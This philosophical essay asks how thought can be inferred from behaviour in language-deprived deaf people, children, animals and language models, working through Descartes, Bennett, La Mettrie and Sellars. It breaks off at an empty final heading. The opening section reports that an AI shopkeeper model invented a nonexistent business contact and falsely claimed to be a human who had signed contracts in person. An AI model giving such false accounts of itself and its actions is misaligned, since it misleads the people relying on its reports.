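# Inferring thought from behaviour: deaf people without language, young children, animals and AI language systems

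## How behaviour can be evidence of thought

The problem of other minds is the philosophical question of how anyone can know that another being has thoughts or experiences, when an observer can see only what that being does. The question rarely causes trouble among adults who share a language, because they can say what they think. It becomes a practical problem with infants, animals, and deaf people who grew up without any language they could perceive. It has recently become one with language models too, which are AI systems trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and converse. These models produce many statements, but people disagree about whether producing them involves any thought.

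Two cases show how loosely thought and fluency may be connected. In the late 1970s Susan Schaller, a sign language interpreter, met a 27-year-old man whom she calls Ildefonso. According to the publisher's summary of her book about him, *A Man Without Words* (UC Press), he was deaf from birth and nobody had taught him even the most basic language. Schaller taught him to sign, and some years later he took her to meet six friends, deaf Mexican men who, by her account, had no language either. In Radiolab's radio documentary *Words* (2010), she recalls them acting out a bullfight. One man played the bull, then the matador, then somebody in the crowd. Another man got up and repeated the scene, adding a detail such as a hat or a person with glasses. She reckoned that they needed perhaps 45 minutes to remind each other of the day they saw a certain woman at the bullfight, which a speaker would do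 in one sentence.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the other case, in which the AI company let its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in a San Francisco office for about a month. On 31 March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, the model wrote about a business deal with "Sarah", a nonexistent person at a partner firm. Soon afterwards it wrote that it had signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), adds that the model had claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

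Most people will accept that the men had a memory but hesitate to say the same of the model, although the model's account was far easier to follow. It is harder to say what justifies the difference. The contract signing never happened, but that doesn't settle the question, because people misremember too and a false belief is still a thought. The bullfight evidence is also uncertain, because Schaller supplied the English sentence herself and nobody seems to have checked whether the men were recalling a bullfight or making one up.

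Deaf people who sign can state a thought as exactly as any speaker, because American Sign Language and the other signed languages of deaf communities are full languages with their own grammar. In American Sign Language, for instance, one long movement can mean putting on a ring, and a short repeated movement can mean the ring itself. Thought is harder to infer in language-deprived deaf people, who grew up without access to any shared spoken or signed language, often as the only deaf member of a hearing family. They may develop home sign, a gesture system worked out with family or friends. In Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010), a commentary on Schaller's story, an anthropologist expects these systems to have a reduced grammar because nobody around the deaf person uses them as a first language, but acknowledges having no firsthand knowledge of the field.

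### Thought, understanding and consciousness

A thought, as meant here, is a state or episode with content that can be true or false, such as believing that a box is empty. Understanding is grasping what words or situations mean, and a being shows it by using and responding to them correctly in new circumstances.

In her first lessons, Schaller signed "Hello, my name is Susan", and Ildefonso signed the same thing back, in roughly the right form but with no idea what it meant. When she made the sign for "book", which looks like opening a book, he picked up the book and opened it. She concluded that he had taken the sign for an order. If she was right, he falsely thought that she wanted the book open, so he had a thought about what she wanted without understanding her sign.

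Consciousness is a separate question. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and presumably that belief feels like nothing. Much of the philosophy of other minds uses pain as its example, so its arguments may not carry over to belief.

### Evidence, meaning and identity

People who say that behaviour "shows" thought may have any of three claims in mind.

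The most modest view is that behaviour is evidence of thought, much as a rash is evidence of measles. A patient can have measles before the rash appears, and a rash can have another cause.

A stronger claim is that behaviour is part of what we mean by "thought". Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool call this weak behaviourism and name Ludwig Wittgenstein as its most influential defender. The argument is that children learn to use words like "think" and "pain" correctly, even though parents cannot look inside their heads to check that they are applying the words to the right things. Correct use must therefore be connected in some way to what everyone can observe. Weak behaviourists claim no more than this, and accept that no statement about a mind translates into a list of movements.

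The strongest claim is the behaviourist criterion, that having a thought consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. The dispositions matter because people hold many beliefs that they are not acting on. On this view, to believe that it is cold outside is to be disposed to put on a scarf before leaving, to advise a guest to take a coat, and so on. The philosopher Rowland Stout, who defends the position in *Behaviourism*, gives the example of a sugar cube wrapped in cellophane, which is still soluble even though it will not dissolve if someone drops it in water. A paralysed patient may likewise be disposed to scream without being able to.

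According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, the psychologist John B. Watson proposed in 1913 that psychologists study behaviour and stop making consciousness an object of observation. This is a rule of laboratory method. It differs from the claims above because a psychologist can follow it without holding any view about what "thought" means.

Strong behaviourists want to explain minds without presupposing them, so they have to describe behaviour in terms that don't already imply thought. The University of Liverpool notes give the example of signing a cheque, which doesn't qualify because nobody signs a cheque without knowing something about banks and money. The explanation has to start from an arm moving across paper. The same strictness is useful for the modest claim that behaviour can be evidence of thought. To say that a man "mimed a bullfight" already credits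 him with meaning to represent one, but Schaller saw only a man charging about a small room. To say that the model "claimed" to have signed a contract goes just as far beyond what the staff received, which was a string of text.

The scarf example raises a difficulty, because someone who believes that it is cold will put on a scarf only if she also wants to stay warm. The belief produces behaviour only in combination with other states. The other main criterion, the functionalist one, builds this into its definition, on which a state is a thought because of its causal role between inputs, other inner states and behaviour, whatever it is made of. The belief that it is cold is whatever state cold air and weather forecasts tend to cause, and which then combines with a wish for warmth to make someone reach for a scarf. Neurons fill that role in people, but the definition allows circuits to fill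 it too.

The behaviourist and functionalist criteria differ on whether a being's internal workings matter. If two beings have exactly the same dispositions to behave, a behaviourist has to credit them with the same thoughts. A functionalist can ask how each produces its behaviour, and may find the right inner states in only one of them. Both criteria have well-known counterexamples, many of them imaginary machines, but behaviour can be evidence of thought even if neither criterion is true.

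### Analogy and explanation

The traditional answer to the problem of other minds is the argument from analogy. I know that pain makes me wince, and that I look under the bed for a shoe because I believe it is there. Another being behaves as I do, so the same kinds of inner state probably cause its behaviour.

The argument from analogy is weak because its sample is so small. A doctor who infers measles from a rash relies on many patients in whom someone confirmed both. With minds, each person has confirmed the connection only in his or her own case, and generalising from one case is very risky, according to the University of Liverpool notes. Versions of the argument also differ on which resemblances count. The version in the notes relies on biological likeness, while others rely on similar behaviour. The choice makes no difference for the men in the apartment, who resemble the observer in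 both ways. It does matter for a language model, because its sentences resemble a person's but its physical make-up and history do not, and the argument provides no way to decide which should count for more.

Inference to the best explanation, the main rival, lets us believe in thoughts for the same reason scientists believe in other unobserved things, which is that they explain the observations better than the alternatives do. It does not need to start from the observer's own case. The philosopher Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, worked out what this requires for animals and very young children. Suppose an animal gives a certain cry whenever a dark patch appears in the middle of a clear sky. Perhaps it has a fixed response to that visual pattern, or perhaps it thinks there is a predator nearby and is warning its group. One occasion is not enough to decide between these,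 so the observer varies the circumstances. If the animal also cries at a certain smell, a rustle and dozens of other things, the first explanation needs a separate reflex for each. The occasions may then have only one thing in common, that each gives the animal evidence of a predator. When no simpler description covers them all, Bennett argues, we are entitled to say the animal believes there is a predator nearby.

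We can use this method to work out which thought to attribute, which we often cannot do from a mere resemblance to ourselves. It can also count against attributing thought to the animal. If a single faint odour turned out to be present every time, we should accept the reflex explanation. Bennett recognises that because beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in pairs, any desire can be made to fit the behaviour by adding a sufficiently odd belief. One could say that the animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought that screaming would bring the eagle down dead. To rule out such explanations, Bennett ties beliefs to what the animal's senses can detect and requires its desires to stay fairly constant over time.

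Researchers often add a rule that one should always prefer the explanation that credits the animal with less. This rule favours deflationary explanations, which account for clever behaviour without the thought it seems to show, for example by cueing, association or memorised text. Bennett accepted the rule for years before he came to treat it only as advice. In his view, if two explanations predict different behaviour, researchers should look for that behaviour, and if they predict the same behaviour, researchers can rely on the ordinary scientific preference for simplicity. He remarks that expecting the "lower" explanation to be right would be bad advice on a planet where most goal-seeking involved sophisticated thinking.

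By this method, the bullfight is fairly clear evidence of thought. Each man added something new that fitted the scene. Copying is the obvious alternative explanation, given how much Ildefonso had copied at first, but it does not explain these additions. The men may have been inventing the bullfight rather than remembering one, but inventing it would also take thought.

The shopkeeper's case is harder to judge. A single belief, that it was a human trader, would explain both the contract signing and the blazer. But Anthropic's instructions told the model that it owned the business, and a system trained on human writing might well produce such sentences in that role whether or not it held that belief. Bennett's method does not apply directly, because he deliberately set language aside. In his view, we can recognise that a speaker means something only because we can find out, independently of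 the words, some of what the speaker thinks and wants. If he is right, fluent text is a poor starting point for inferring thought.

### How much a piece of behaviour counts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the comparison exact. Let *T* be the hypothesis that a certain thought lies behind some behaviour, and *B* the behaviour. In its odds form the rule is:

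P(T | B) / P(not-T | B) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(B | T) / P(B | not-T)]

After we see the behaviour, the odds that the thought is present equal the odds before we saw it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the behaviour is with the thought than without it.

Some invented numbers show how the likelihood ratio works. The men and the model both start with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, which is unfair to the men but isolates the effect of the behaviour. If men with a bullfight in mind would put on such a performance with probability 0.3, and men with nothing of the kind in mind would do so with probability 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 30 and the odds rise to 7.5 to 1, or about 88 per cent. If a model with a belief about a past meeting would produce a fluent account of it with probability 0.9, and a model with no beliefs would produce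 the same account with probability 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 and the odds rise to 3 to 8, or about 27 per cent.

Given the thought, the model's behaviour was three times as probable as the men's, which is the measure that impresses people. But it raised the probability of thought only a little, because it was also probable without the thought. Behaviour is evidence of thought only to the extent that it would be unlikely otherwise, and nearly every dispute about a particular child, animal or machine is about P(B | not-T), the probability of the behaviour without the thought.

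A good deflationary explanation raises P(B | not-T), which takes away the support that the behaviour seemed to give, but it does not show that there is no thought. In the example, the probability that the model thinks still ended slightly above where it began. Repetition also helps less than one might expect, because likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten more fluent anecdotes from the same model, with the same training behind them, add little to the first.

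The calculation means something different to a strong behaviourist, who holds that having a thought just is having the right dispositions. On this view, the full set of dispositions cannot occur without the thought, but it is still uncertain whether the few performances anyone has watched come from that full set.

### The false-belief test

The false-belief test, used in research on children, deaf adults, apes and language models, examines whether a subject expects someone to act on a belief that the subject knows to be false. In the standard spoken version, an experimenter tells a child a short story, usually with dolls or pictures. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and somebody moves it while the character is away. The child must then say where the character will look. In a comic-strip version that the psychologist Ann Senghas describes on Radiolab, a boy puts his toy train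 under the bed and goes to eat a sandwich, and his little brother hides the train in the toy box. Most children over five correctly answer that the boy will look under the bed. Experimenters commonly also ask where the object was at first and where it is now, to check that the child followed the story.

The boy's belief has to be false because a true belief would not show whose beliefs the child is using. Bennett suggests that a two-year-old predicts what people will do from what they want and what the child itself believes, whereas a five-year-old uses those people's beliefs instead of its own. Both methods give the same answer as long as the train stays where the boy left it. Once it has been moved, the younger child's method predicts that he will look in the toy box.

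How much a correct answer proves again depends on the alternative. A child who is guessing between two places will be right half the time, so one correct answer at most doubles the odds of competence over guessing, and four correct answers to independent stories multiply them by at most 16. A single correct answer is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis that the child simply reports where the train is, since such a child would hardly ever give it. But it is no evidence against a third possibility, that the child has no idea of belief and has only learned that people look for things where they left them, because a child following that rule would pass the standard test every time. To test for this, one might change the story so that the boy watches through the window while his brother moves the train. A child following the rule will still say "under the bed", while a child who is keeping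 track of what the boy believes will say "toy box".

Failure on the test must be interpreted with the same care. The child has to follow a story and understand a question, so a wrong answer may reflect a difficulty with language. This is one reason psychologists devised versions that measure where infants look. The test also concerns thoughts about other people's thoughts, so a child can fail it and still have beliefs about the world. A three-year-old who wrongly says that the boy will look in the toy box still seems to believe, correctly, that the train is there.

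## Descartes on talking machines and deaf people who invent signs

The French philosopher René Descartes compared machines, animals and deaf people in part 5 of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He believed that he could explain a living body like a clock, by the arrangement and motion of its parts, and that this was enough to explain everything animals do. He thought humans also have an immaterial soul, whose nature is to think. Since nobody can see a soul, he needed an outward sign to tell which bodies have one.

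### The language test and the action test

Descartes says that if a machine had the organs and outward shape of an ape, we would have no way of telling it from a real ape. If a machine looked like a human being and imitated our actions as far as was practically possible, he says two tests would still show that it was not human.

One of Descartes's tests concerns language. In the English text at IntraText, he allows that a machine might utter words, and even words that fit what people do to it. It might ask what you want if you touch it in one place, and cry out that it is hurt if you touch it in another. But he says it could not vary its words to reply appropriately to whatever anyone says in its presence, as even the dullest human being can.

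Descartes's other test is of action. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, as a clock measures time better than we can. But it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its organs and not from knowledge. Descartes calls reason "an universal instrument", meaning that it is available on every occasion, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that no machine could in practice contain enough different organs to cope with all the circumstances of life.

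Some invented numbers show why this argument seemed so convincing. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a billion billion of them made sense, there would be a trillion remarks, and a machine with a separate part for each would need a trillion parts. The argument is weak because it assumes that each reply needs its own part. A machine that follows general rules can respond to remarks its builder never listed, and Descartes gives no reason why an arrangement of parts could not carry out such rules.

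Descartes calls this "morally impossible" rather than absolutely impossible. Elsewhere he calls a matter morally certain when it is certain enough for ordinary life, though God might have arranged things otherwise. In terms of the likelihood ratio, he thinks apt conversation is extremely improbable without thought.

Descartes was much less impressed by clever action. In a letter of 1646 to the Marquess of Newcastle, which Appalachian State University reproduces at length, he points out that people often walk and eat without thinking about it, and put out their hands when they fall even if they have resolved not to. He had heard that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across streams in which they would drown if awake. He argues that if we can do all this without thought, animals can too, and concludes that no outward action except the use of words or other signs proves that a body has thoughts.

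### Why deaf people pass and parrots fail

Descartes then applies the tests to animals. He argues that a lack of speech organs doesn't explain why animals don't talk, because these organs are neither sufficient nor necessary for language. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but do not speak in a way that shows they understand what they say. People deaf from birth, who he supposed lacked the organs of speech, invent signs and make their thoughts known to companions who take the time to learn them. He was wrong about the anatomy, since deaf people usually have normal vocal organs, but his argument only requires that they communicate without speaking.

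The signs Descartes describes sound like home sign, and he gives them the same weight as words. In his letter to Newcastle, he sets two conditions for words or signs to count as evidence of thought. They must be relevant to some topic, which excludes parrots but not madmen, whose talk is about something even when it does not follow reason. They must also not express a passion such as hunger, fear or hope. If you teach a magpie to say good-day to its mistress by giving it a titbit each time, its "good-day" expresses only the hope of eating.

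By this standard, a deaf man who points at bread when he is hungry has given no more evidence of thought than the magpie has. The mimed bullfight is much stronger evidence, because nobody in the room stood to gain anything from the bull. Descartes asserts that deaf people all invent signs for their thoughts, but he describes no particular deaf person and does not mention what any of them signed about. Finding out what deaf people without a shared language think about requires observation.

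The comparison with parrots also depends on how long the observer watches. When Ildefonso copied Schaller's first signs, he was doing what a parrot does, and he would have failed a test given only on that day.

Descartes has a further argument that animals have no reason at all. He says that talking requires very little reason, and that animals of one species differ in ability just as people do. So if apes or parrots had any reason, the best of them should talk at least as well as the least able child, and none of them does. This argument assumes that a creature with some reason would need nothing else to acquire language. He defends a similar assumption in the letter, where he argues that dogs express their passions to us and so would express their thoughts if they had any. But conveying a belief about yesterday may be much harder than growling, and a creature might have the belief without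 any means of conveying it.

### What Descartes says about babies

Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher who admired Descartes but hated this part of his philosophy, saw that babies were a problem for it. *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine* (Cohen, 1936) gives their exchange of 1648–49 in English. More begins with animals, arguing that a parrot that begs with words must at least know that it wants food, and that a dog that has stolen a morsel slinks away as if it knew what it had done. Descartes replies on 5 February 1649 that nobody can prove whether animals think, because the human mind cannot reach into theirs. He relies on probability, and above all on language, which he calls "the one certain indication" of hidden thought in a body.

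More replied on 5 March that babies cry, laugh and get angry but don't speak for months, and that Descartes presumably believed they had rational souls anyway. Descartes answered on 15 April that babies and animals are different cases. He wrote that he would not judge that babies had minds unless he saw that they were "of the same nature as adults", whereas animals never grow up to a level at which one can find any certain sign of thought in them.

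Descartes does not mention anything that babies do. He could hardly appeal to their crying and laughing, because he counted these as expressions of passion, which a machine could produce. He concludes that babies think because adults talk, and therefore think, and babies are the same kind of being as adults.

It follows that a being can fail the language test and still have thoughts, if others of its kind pass. Descartes could have credited a deaf man with thought on this ground even if the man had never made a sign. So the invented signs are in the argument mainly to show what parrots lack.

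The meaning of "the same nature" is less clear. For Descartes it included having an immaterial soul, which nobody can observe in a baby. He could not appeal to bodily likeness, because in February he had dismissed as a childhood prejudice the inference that animals think because they have eyes, ears and tongues like ours. The remaining evidence is that babies grow into speakers and puppies don't. This is good evidence that a baby will think one day, but it doesn't show that the baby thinks now, any more than a caterpillar's growing into a butterfly shows that it can already fly.

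We also can't learn anything from kinship about which thoughts a baby has. To find out whether a baby believes its rattle is still under the blanket, we have to look at what the baby does.

Suppose a machine behaved exactly as a six-month-old baby does. A parity argument holds that if certain behaviour justifies attributing thought to one being, the same behaviour justifies attributing it to any other. If Descartes is right about babies, the argument fails here, because the baby's behaviour is not what justifies attributing thought to it. He can consistently attribute thought to the baby and deny it to the machine. But kinship matters only for beings that fail the tests, so it gives no reason to deny thought to a machine that passes them.

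### What passing would prove

Most commentators take passing Descartes's tests to show reason and failing them to show the lack of it. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, lists Bennett and the linguist Noam Chomsky among these commentators. On Newman's own reading, failing can show that behaviour is mechanical, but passing never establishes that there is reason behind it.

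The disagreement is over what Descartes thought machines could not do. He may have meant that no machine could do certain things, such as hold an intelligent conversation. Newman thinks he meant that no machine could do them in a certain way, by choosing words to express a thought. Observing the conversation might not reveal how it was produced, just as the last domino in a row falls the same way whether a lever or a person's hand pushed the first. Newman supports this reading with the earlier *Treatise on Man*, which Descartes left unpublished, about a soulless human body that God makes out of earth. Descartes grants this body more kinds of movement than he could imagine.

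Newman calls the procedure unmasking and illustrates it with a digger wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. She seems to inspect the burrow because she wants to know whether it is safe. If that is her reason, and someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she should fetch it and take it straight in, since she has just looked. Instead, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. On one occasion this happened forty times. She lacks the adaptability we would expect if the assumption were true, so we should drop the assumption and conclude that the inspection is a fixed routine.

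The wasp shows that a negative test can be useful if it looks for the right kind of failure. She fails at the very task she seemed to have mastered, after a change that anyone who understood the task would handle easily. Descartes argues more loosely that if animals owed their best performances to reason, they would do better than us in everything, but many people play chess brilliantly and cannot cook. Even the wasp's failure, on the cautious version that Newman prefers, shows only that this piece of behaviour was not reasoned, not that the creature has no reason at all. Ildefonso's first signs were likewise mere copying, but this did not show that he lacked reason.

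Newman's reading is hard to reconcile with Descartes's letters. Descartes told Newcastle that relevant signs are the only outward actions that can show an observer that a body contains a soul with thoughts. Newman admits that this looks like a positive test, but says that it is the only passage in which Descartes discusses one and that it leaves too many questions open. Yet in Cohen's translation, Descartes twice tells More that language is a certain sign or proof of thought. Newman could reply that "language" in these letters already means the expression of thought. The remark would then be true, but an observer could not use it as a test, because he would have to know that thought was present before he could call the sounds language. I think this reply saves Newman's reading but makes the letters rather pointless, and the usual reading seems the better account of what Descartes told his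 correspondents.

If a machine passed both tests, then on the usual reading we should conclude that it has reason, and Descartes would have to add that it has an immaterial soul. He might well have preferred to stop treating conversation as a sign of reason. He trusted that sign because he thought no mere arrangement of parts could converse, and the machine would show that he was wrong. Someone who does not believe in immaterial souls could instead conclude that an arrangement of parts can reason.

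On Newman's negative reading, we learn only that nobody has yet shown the machine to be mindless, and it may or may not reason. But the same is true of our neighbours, so we would need some further ground, such as kinship, for believing that they think. This reading also makes it easy to confuse what is possible with what is likely. God could perhaps build a mindless machine that converses perfectly, but good conversation is still evidence of thought if mindless machines would nearly always break down under long and varied questioning.

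The choice between the readings now matters in practice because of language models. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that they appear to do what Descartes called "not conceivable", which is to give a suitable answer to whatever anyone says to them. (Alan Turing, who later proposed a conversation test for machines, knew of Descartes's test.) *Language and Thought* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across all subjects, which comes close to the universal instrument. But Descartes had in mind "all the occurrences of life", most of which do not take place in text. By contrast, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in sentences that resemble the products of human thought but are not enough evidence of a mind.

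Descartes could not have considered that possibility, because the machines he knew had not learned from enormous amounts of human conversation. Whichever reading of Descartes is right, we need evidence to tell how well a model that doesn't think could converse after such training.

### La Mettrie's ape and the speaking machines

The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie accepted Descartes's account of animals as machines and extended it to people. In *Man a Machine* (1747), he claims that only physicians have a right to speak about the soul, and he treats thinking as something the brain does, just as legs walk. He found his best argument in the work of Johann Conrad Amman, who had published a method for teaching deaf people to speak. *Speaking Machines, the Trial of Articulation, and Deaf Education in Modern France* (Arnaud, 2022) explains that, as La Mettrie understood the method, pupils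 repeated words over and over and, because they could not hear themselves, learned to recognise each sound by the trembling it caused in the throat and ear.

La Mettrie reasoned that if people who had never heard a word could learn to talk, other creatures might also be silent because no one had taught them. He proposed teaching a young ape with an intelligent face, using the methods that worked with deaf pupils. EBSCO's summary of the book quotes his hope that the ape would become "a perfect man, a little gentleman". He also thought that an automaton like the flute player built by the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson could speak if it were given a few more parts.

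La Mettrie has a fair objection to Descartes's claim that animals would talk if they could reason at all. An untaught ape would be silent whether or not it could think, so its silence is weak evidence that it can't. But Descartes could have answered that deaf people invent signs without a teacher, and that he knew of no ape that had done so. Amman's deaf pupils also had human brains, and many of them presumably had signs of their own before he met them, so his success with them is little evidence of what he could have done with an ape. La Mettrie only proposed teaching an ape, so he had no results to report.

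La Mettrie's argument also changed the position of deaf people. Descartes had grouped them with speakers, apart from animals and machines. As Arnaud points out, La Mettrie made speech itself the criterion, which grouped untaught deaf people with the apes. He thought the first ideas entered the mind through learning to pronounce words. If so, a deaf person who had never learned to speak would have very little to think with, and any signs they used would be much weaker evidence of thought than Descartes supposed.

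Pierre Desloges, a deaf bookbinder in Paris, took the opposite view. He had lost his hearing at seven and learned to sign at 27 from a deaf Italian servant. In 1779 he attacked the teaching methods of the priest Claude-François Deschamps, who gave priority to speech and lip-reading. Desloges wrote that educating deaf people without signs could only turn them into "speaking machines". He argued that drilling sounds taught pupils nothing about what the sounds meant, and that deaf people already had a language of signs that made them observe and analyse the world.

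A canon named Mical had made a real talking machine in 1778, a ceramic head that could utter a few phrases, and in 1784 he exhibited two large bronze ones. The anatomist Félix Vicq d'Azyr judged the bronze heads a very imperfect imitation of the human voice, while another writer thought they said enough that nobody would refuse them "the gift of speech". An anonymous count who reviewed them in the *Journal de Paris* noticed that spectators who had just heard four phrases immediately wanted the machines to say every word in the dictionary. He doubted that a larger vocabulary would help, arguing that even people of very limited intelligence put some intention into what they say, while a parrot or an automaton puts in none.

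Teachers kept using the comparison for more than a century, some of them against deaf people. The abbé Sicard, first director of the national institute for deaf people in Paris, described a deaf child before schooling as a "walking machine", inferior in some respects to an animal. He meant to show how much education could do, but he had inferred that the child's mind was empty because the child lacked the only language he was looking for. The remark caused an uproar, and he later had second thoughts about it.

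Auguste Houdin, who opened a school in 1865 to teach deaf children to speak, defended the drills. He said that hearing children also begin by spelling and reciting mechanically, and that speech stops being mechanical once pupils use it to express their thoughts. He had a point, since few people understand a new language before they have copied some of it. Louis Capon, a deaf teacher who ran a school in Normandy, was less confident. In 1892 he warned that a pupil who learned unexplained spoken phrases "will not know at which moment to use an expression". Descartes had expected this failing in a talking machine, but here it showed only that the pupil had not understood the phrases. A teacher who knew the pupil's signs could ask what the pupil did understand, which was impossible with Mical's heads.

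## Sellars's account of thought as modelled on speech

Descartes took speech to be a sign of thoughts that existed before it, whereas La Mettrie believed that people got their first ideas by learning to talk. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars partly agreed with both. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he accepted that thoughts cause what people say, but argued that we get our concept of a thought from the way we talk about speech. If he is right, we need to explain how that concept can apply to beings that have never spoken.

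### The story of Jones

Sellars makes his case with a story he calls "anthropological science fiction", about prehistoric people whose language describes only public objects and their public properties. They can say that a fruit is red or that a man is running. They have words like "and", "not" and "all", and they can say what would happen in other circumstances, such as that the man would stop if someone called him. But they have no words for thoughts or feelings. Sellars calls this a Rylean language after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that statements about people's minds are really about what they do and would do.

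Sellars then adds two resources to the language. One lets the people discuss what words mean and whether statements are true. They can say, for example, that "Es regnet" means it is raining. The other lets them construct theories that explain what they observe by supposing there are things they cannot observe, as scientists do when they explain the pressure of a gas by the motion of molecules.

A genius named Jones now wonders why his neighbours behave intelligently even when they are silent. Suppose one woman mends a net while saying "This knot is loose, so I'll tie it again", and another does the same work equally well without a word. Jones theorises that both women have inner episodes similar to speech, which he calls thoughts, and that these guide what they do. When anyone speaks aloud, the words are the last stage of a process that began inside. Sellars gives the example of a hungry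 person who says "Here is an edible object" and eats it. According to Jones, the person eats because of hunger and an inner utterance of that sentence, not because of the spoken one.

Anyone who explains one thing on the model of another has to say where the likeness ends. Sellars calls this the commentary on the model. Jones's commentary is that no hidden tongue moves and that inner speech makes no sound. Thoughts are like spoken sentences in that they mean something. Jones doesn't say what thoughts consist of, so they may turn out to be events in the brain. He also doesn't assume that they feel like anything, so his theory is about thought, not consciousness.

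Finally, Jones teaches the theory to everyone. If Dick looks at the sky and brings in his washing, Tom can say "Dick is thinking that it will rain". At first, Dick can say the same of himself only by observing his own behaviour. Jones then trains him by applauding when his behaviour supports the statement "I am thinking that it will rain" and frowning when it doesn't. In time Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without this evidence.

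The story offers a way to avoid the main weakness of the argument from analogy, which is that it relies on a single case. Dick does not have to generalise from his own thoughts, because he learned to apply the concept of a thought to Tom as early as he applied it to himself. Sellars concludes that the concept of a thought includes the idea that behaviour is evidence for thoughts, just as the concept of a molecule includes the idea that the behaviour of gases is evidence for molecules.

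Ryle had called the idea of such inner episodes a category mistake, meaning a confusion about what sort of thing a word stands for. Sellars agrees that it would be a mistake to think of the inflammability of wood as a hidden burning that becomes visible when someone puts the wood on a fire. But he thinks that thoughts are "in" people in much the same sense that fast-moving molecules really are in still air. He also suspects that Ryle's account is circular, because we can hardly explain what makes behaviour intelligent without mentioning thinking.

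### Whether speech or thought comes first

Ausonio Marras (1973), in *On Sellars’ Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, explains that Sellars distinguishes two orders. Thoughts come first in the order of being, because they cause meaningful speech, but speech comes first in the order of conceiving, because we form the concept of a thought by extending the concept of meaningful speech. It is not odd for the orders to differ. As Rosenthal (2025) points out in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, people know about physical objects long before they learn about the particles that compose them.

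Roderick Chisholm took the opposite view in his published letters to Sellars. He wrote that thoughts "would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities", meaning that they would still be about something. Sellars could accept this as a claim about the order of being, but he denied that we must therefore understand speech in terms of thought.

Rosenthal argues that noticing our own thoughts doesn't explain where we get the concept of a thought, though many people would say it does. To notice that I am thinking that it is raining, I must already be able to classify thoughts by their content, and it is unclear how consciousness alone could teach me to do that. He adds that we also have unconscious thoughts, as when the solution to a nagging problem suddenly occurs to someone. Even if all our thoughts were unconscious, we could work out what other people meant from how their words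 fitted with their other words, their actions and their surroundings.

The concept of a thought may instead be innate. Rosenthal dismisses this idea as "a colorful way of saying we have no explanation" unless it has independent support. His dismissal seems hasty, since experiments on infants who cannot yet talk might provide such support.

Rosenthal also changes the reason for positing thoughts. His mythical ancestors want to know why people say what they say, so a being that never says anything would give them nothing to explain. Sellars's Jones instead starts from intelligent behaviour that occurs in silence, which a being without language might well display.

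### What gives words their meaning

Jones can model thoughts on speech only if he can already tell what speech means, so his method would be circular if the meaning of a sentence were just the thought behind it. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) therefore explains meaning by function, using chess as an analogy. A piece is a bishop because of how it moves, whatever its material or shape. Similarly, to say that the German "und" means "and" is to say that it does the same job in German as "and" does in English, not to connect it with an idea in anyone's head.

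Sellars considers three kinds of move essential to any language, which Tripodi illustrates with the colour word "orange" in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*. Language entry transitions go from perception to words, as when a speaker sees something orange and says "orange". Intra-linguistic moves go from words to words, as when the speaker explains that orange is lighter than red but darker than yellow, or concludes from "It's orange all over" that it isn't blue. Language departure transitions go from words to action, as when the speaker says "I shall catch an orange thing" and then reaches for an orange pencil.

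A word may depend on some of them more than others. "And", for example, mostly connects sentences. Sellars says it would be absurd to credit Tom with saying "It is not raining" if Tom, in all seriousness, were also inclined to say "It is raining and it is not raining". Tom would be making the right noises without using them as we do. Sellars thinks the combinations speakers avoid matter far more than the ones they produce.

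An obvious objection is that people who say something also know what it means, and that this must involve more than producing sounds. Sellars agrees that thinking out loud differs from parroting, but he thinks the difference is that a speaker's utterances fit together, and fit the circumstances, in a way a parrot's do not. Ildefonso copied the signs for "Hello, my name is Susan" but could do nothing else with them. On Sellars's account, his failure to understand the signs consisted in that inability, and we don't need to explain it by supposing that some inner accompaniment was missing.

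Sellars also tries to explain how anyone learns the rules of a language. If a child had to understand a rule before using a word correctly, it would need a language in which to understand the rule, and another in which to learn the rules of that one, without end. Yet a child whose words conformed to the rules only by chance would not be using a language either. Sellars's answer is what he calls pattern-governed behaviour. In Tripodi's example, a small child utters "orange" in front of something orange and an adult applauds. After enough training the child does this regularly without knowing the rule. The regularity is not accidental, because the adult knows the rule and encouraged whatever conformed to it. Sellars says that until the child has mastered how the sounds work in the language, we call them words "only by courtesy and anticipation".

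Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves are or gives any basis for evaluating them. He also complains that Sellars models thought only on speech addressed to oneself, and so neglects how people use language to cooperate.

Sellars never says how many moves a speaker must master. He regards this as flexible because how we classify a word depends on our purpose. If Germans used "oder" only to mean "one or the other or both", and we used "or" only to mean "one or the other but not both", we could still say for some purposes that "oder" means "or", because their uses have much in common. For stricter purposes, we could say only that the two words are similar.

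### Applying the concept to beings that never speak

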